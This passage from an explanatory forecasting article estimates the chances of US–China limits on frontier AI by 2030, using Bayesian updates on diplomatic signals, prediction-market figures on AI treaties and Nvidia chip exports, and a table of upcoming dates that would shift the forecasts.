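At their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi hugged at the foot of the aircraft stairs, and Trump told Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" while both were in charge, Ng reported. Presidents who have agreed to meet nearly always say something warm, so the illustrative probabilities of such warmth are 0.9 if limits are coming and 0.85 if they are not. That raises the probability of limits from 5 percent to 5.3 percent. A forecaster who treats the hug as a change of policy, with a likelihood ratio of 3, gets 14 percent.

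The topics officials work on between meetings are better evidence. Before Shenzhen, they held the first session of a new Board of Trade and were planning the first meeting of its working group on agriculture. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls. Quick progress on soybeans may even mean that both governments are avoiding the harder subjects.

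The same caution applies to remarks about chips. Huang called selling Blackwell to China "a real possibility" in August 2025, but fifteen months later Washington had still not allowed it.

### Reading the US side alone

Limits require both governments to be willing. Suppose Washington has a 20 percent chance of becoming willing by 2030 and Beijing has a 25 percent chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.25, or 5 percent. Then a change in US controls convinces the forecaster to raise Washington's figure to 30 percent. If the forecaster updates only that figure, the joint chance rises to 7.5 percent. But if the same change makes Beijing suspicious and lowers its figure to 17 percent, the joint chance is 5.1 percent, almost the same as before.

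The two governments' decisions are unlikely to be fully independent, since each would be more willing to accept limits if it thought the other would. This is another reason to estimate both. The H200 shows how large the error can be when a forecast considers only one side, because anyone who forecast Chinese computing power from American licences alone was wrong by a factor of about ten.

### What forecasters have published

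Published forecasts provide a starting probability that doesn't depend on one person's mood. Few of them concern a US–China agreement on AI. The figures below all date from June 2026 or earlier, so they predate both the first session of the dialogue and the remote-access rule.

- On 4 June 2026 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, showed 9 percent for "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" There were 144 forecasters.
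- Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In July 2025 the figures were 19 percent for 2030, 30 percent for 2035 and 40 percent for 2040.
- Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* required a treaty "signed by the US and China". In January 2025, 19 forecasters gave 35 percent for 2030 and 71 percent for 2040.
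- Manifold's *AI singularity props*, on a site where people bet play money, showed 6 percent in March 2026 for an agreement "restricting frontier AI research to mitigate extinction risks". Both governments would have to sign it before 1 January 2027.
- Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026) asks about a joint document by 31 December 2027 with a "specific commitment to a shared technical safety benchmark or evaluation framework". It showed 25 percent, but with no traders. The automated system that wrote the question put the chance at 7 percent in April 2026.

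Different wording may explain part of the gap between the two treaty figures for 2030, 35 and 19 percent. A government can sign a treaty years before it becomes a party, and the United States would need the agreement of two-thirds of the Senate before becoming one. The two readings were also taken six months apart, with a change of president in between. A treaty that only "monitors" AI would count under either wording, even if it limited nothing.

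The 9 percent forecast on Metaculus is closer to the subject, but judging by its title, it covers any limit, whether or not there is a way to check it. It is therefore best read as an upper bound on the chance of a checkable limit. The 6 percent on Manifold looks too high by comparison. At the same monthly rate, 6 percent over about nine months becomes roughly 20 percent by the end of 2028, more than twice the Metaculus figure, even though the Metaculus condition is looser. Bettors have little to gain from correcting the odds on a long shot in a small play-money market.

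Manifold's benchmark question has the most useful wording. Near-identical statements count as joint if both governments release them within 24 hours. A vague promise to "work toward safety" does not count, nor does an agreement to recognise each other's separate standards. The Washington texts of September 2026 were nearly identical, but they would not count because they promised only an exchange of views.

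Good Judgment Open (2025) used a simpler test for a question about a US–China trade agreement. A joint statement counted, but both governments had to acknowledge the agreement publicly. Trump's "joint guardrails" from Shenzhen would probably fail that test.

Markets on chip sales have had more trading, though still not much. One on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, resolves Yes if H200s are "physically delivered to, received in, or imported into mainland China" before 1 January 2027. A single chip is enough, but licences, orders and deliveries to Hong Kong do not count. The price implied a 65 percent chance on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will Nvidia H200 chips be delivered to China before 2027?*, and 80 percent in mid-June, according to Octagon AI. The batches that reportedly reached ByteDance and Tencent in August appear to meet the condition. The market could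 therefore resolve Yes even if Beijing turns away most of the chips on offer.

Polymarket, a prediction market site, ran a market on whether the Trump administration would announce "any reduction, suspension, exemption, or other relief" from AI-related export restrictions on China by 22 May 2026. "Expressions of openness" did not qualify, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that displays the market's trades. Orrery's *Will Trump announce AI export restrictions relief for China?* (2026) recorded a price of 10 percent on 18 May, and the price then fell almost to zero. News of the H200 licences had come out a few days before 18 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing. Traders apparently did not regard licences under an existing rule as relief from that rule.

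Two more Manifold questions concern the best chips. In May 2026, *Will Nvidia resume selling its top GPUs to China* showed a 24 percent chance of sales "as they were before the 2022 export controls" by 1 April 2027. A bar on Blackwell sales would almost guarantee that this question resolves no. The other question showed a 16 percent chance that month that, in 2026, either the United States "officially removes export controls on current-generation, high-performance AI chips" or major organisations in the two countries announce a joint frontier model.

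A forecaster who starts from the Metaculus figure of 9 percent can use the same ratios as before. The ordinary tightening lowers the forecast to 7.8 percent, and the loosening tied in writing to an AI commitment raises it to 50 percent.

### Dates to watch

Deciding in advance what each result would mean makes it harder to fit a story to the news afterwards. The table starts from three illustrative forecasts: a 70 percent chance that the AI dialogue meets in the first half of 2027, a 30 percent chance that the incident channel is working by the end of 2027, and a 5 percent chance of checkable limits by the end of 2030. Each row shows the updated forecasts if only that row's result occurs.

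| Date | Result | Dialogue meets | Channel works | Checkable limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, defence bill | Chip measures become law | 70% | 30% | 4.7% |
| | Congress drops them | 70% | 30% | 7.3% |
| December 2026, G20 in Miami | Matching texts name officials and procedures for the channel | 88% | 72% | 7.3% |
| | Warm words and differing accounts | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| | The presidents cancel their meeting | 48% | 18% | 4.5% |
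| 10 January 2027, truce expires | Another short extension | 75% | 32% | 5% |
| | Both sides enforce the returning controls | 28% | 11% | 3.6% |
| | A wider deal ties controls to a written AI commitment | 92% | 77% | 34% |
| 17 February 2027, remote-access licences due | BIS licenses most existing rentals, with no AI terms | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| | BIS refuses most, and Beijing restricts minerals | 58% | 23% | 4.5% |
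| | Beijing suspends the AI dialogue | 19% | 8% | 3.1% |

If Congress drops the chip measures, the reason matters more to the forecast than the decision itself. The 7.3 percent figure allows for the possibility that the White House wants to keep Blackwell available for a bargain over AI. If the cause was lobbying or a dispute over Iran, the forecast should go back to 5 percent. Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and senators can ask him directly whether anyone has discussed trading chips for AI commitments. A documented yes would change the forecast more than the vote on the bill.

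The September agreement promised an incident channel. The text to look for in Miami is the procedural next step, which would name the officials who answer the channel, define an incident and set a deadline for responding. Another agreement that humans should control AI would add a shared statement but do little to raise the other forecasts.

Another truce extension should change the forecast little, because the two governments agreed to one in September while stuck on much else. *Xi leaves Washington with trade truce extended to January* (Stan, 2026) reported that the extension came without deals on Taiwan or Iran. Since a lapse by itself would bring the controls back, the 28 percent applies only if BIS starts enforcing the Affiliates Rule and China's commerce ministry does the same with its October 2025 notices. A partial sign may follow on 27 January, when China's separate suspension of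 its gallium ban expires.

The February deadline may pass with no visible result, because BIS keeps licence applications confidential. A lack of news from Washington should therefore not change the forecasts. The first public evidence is more likely to come from data-centre operators in Malaysia or Singapore, who will have to tell their Chinese customers whether they can stay.
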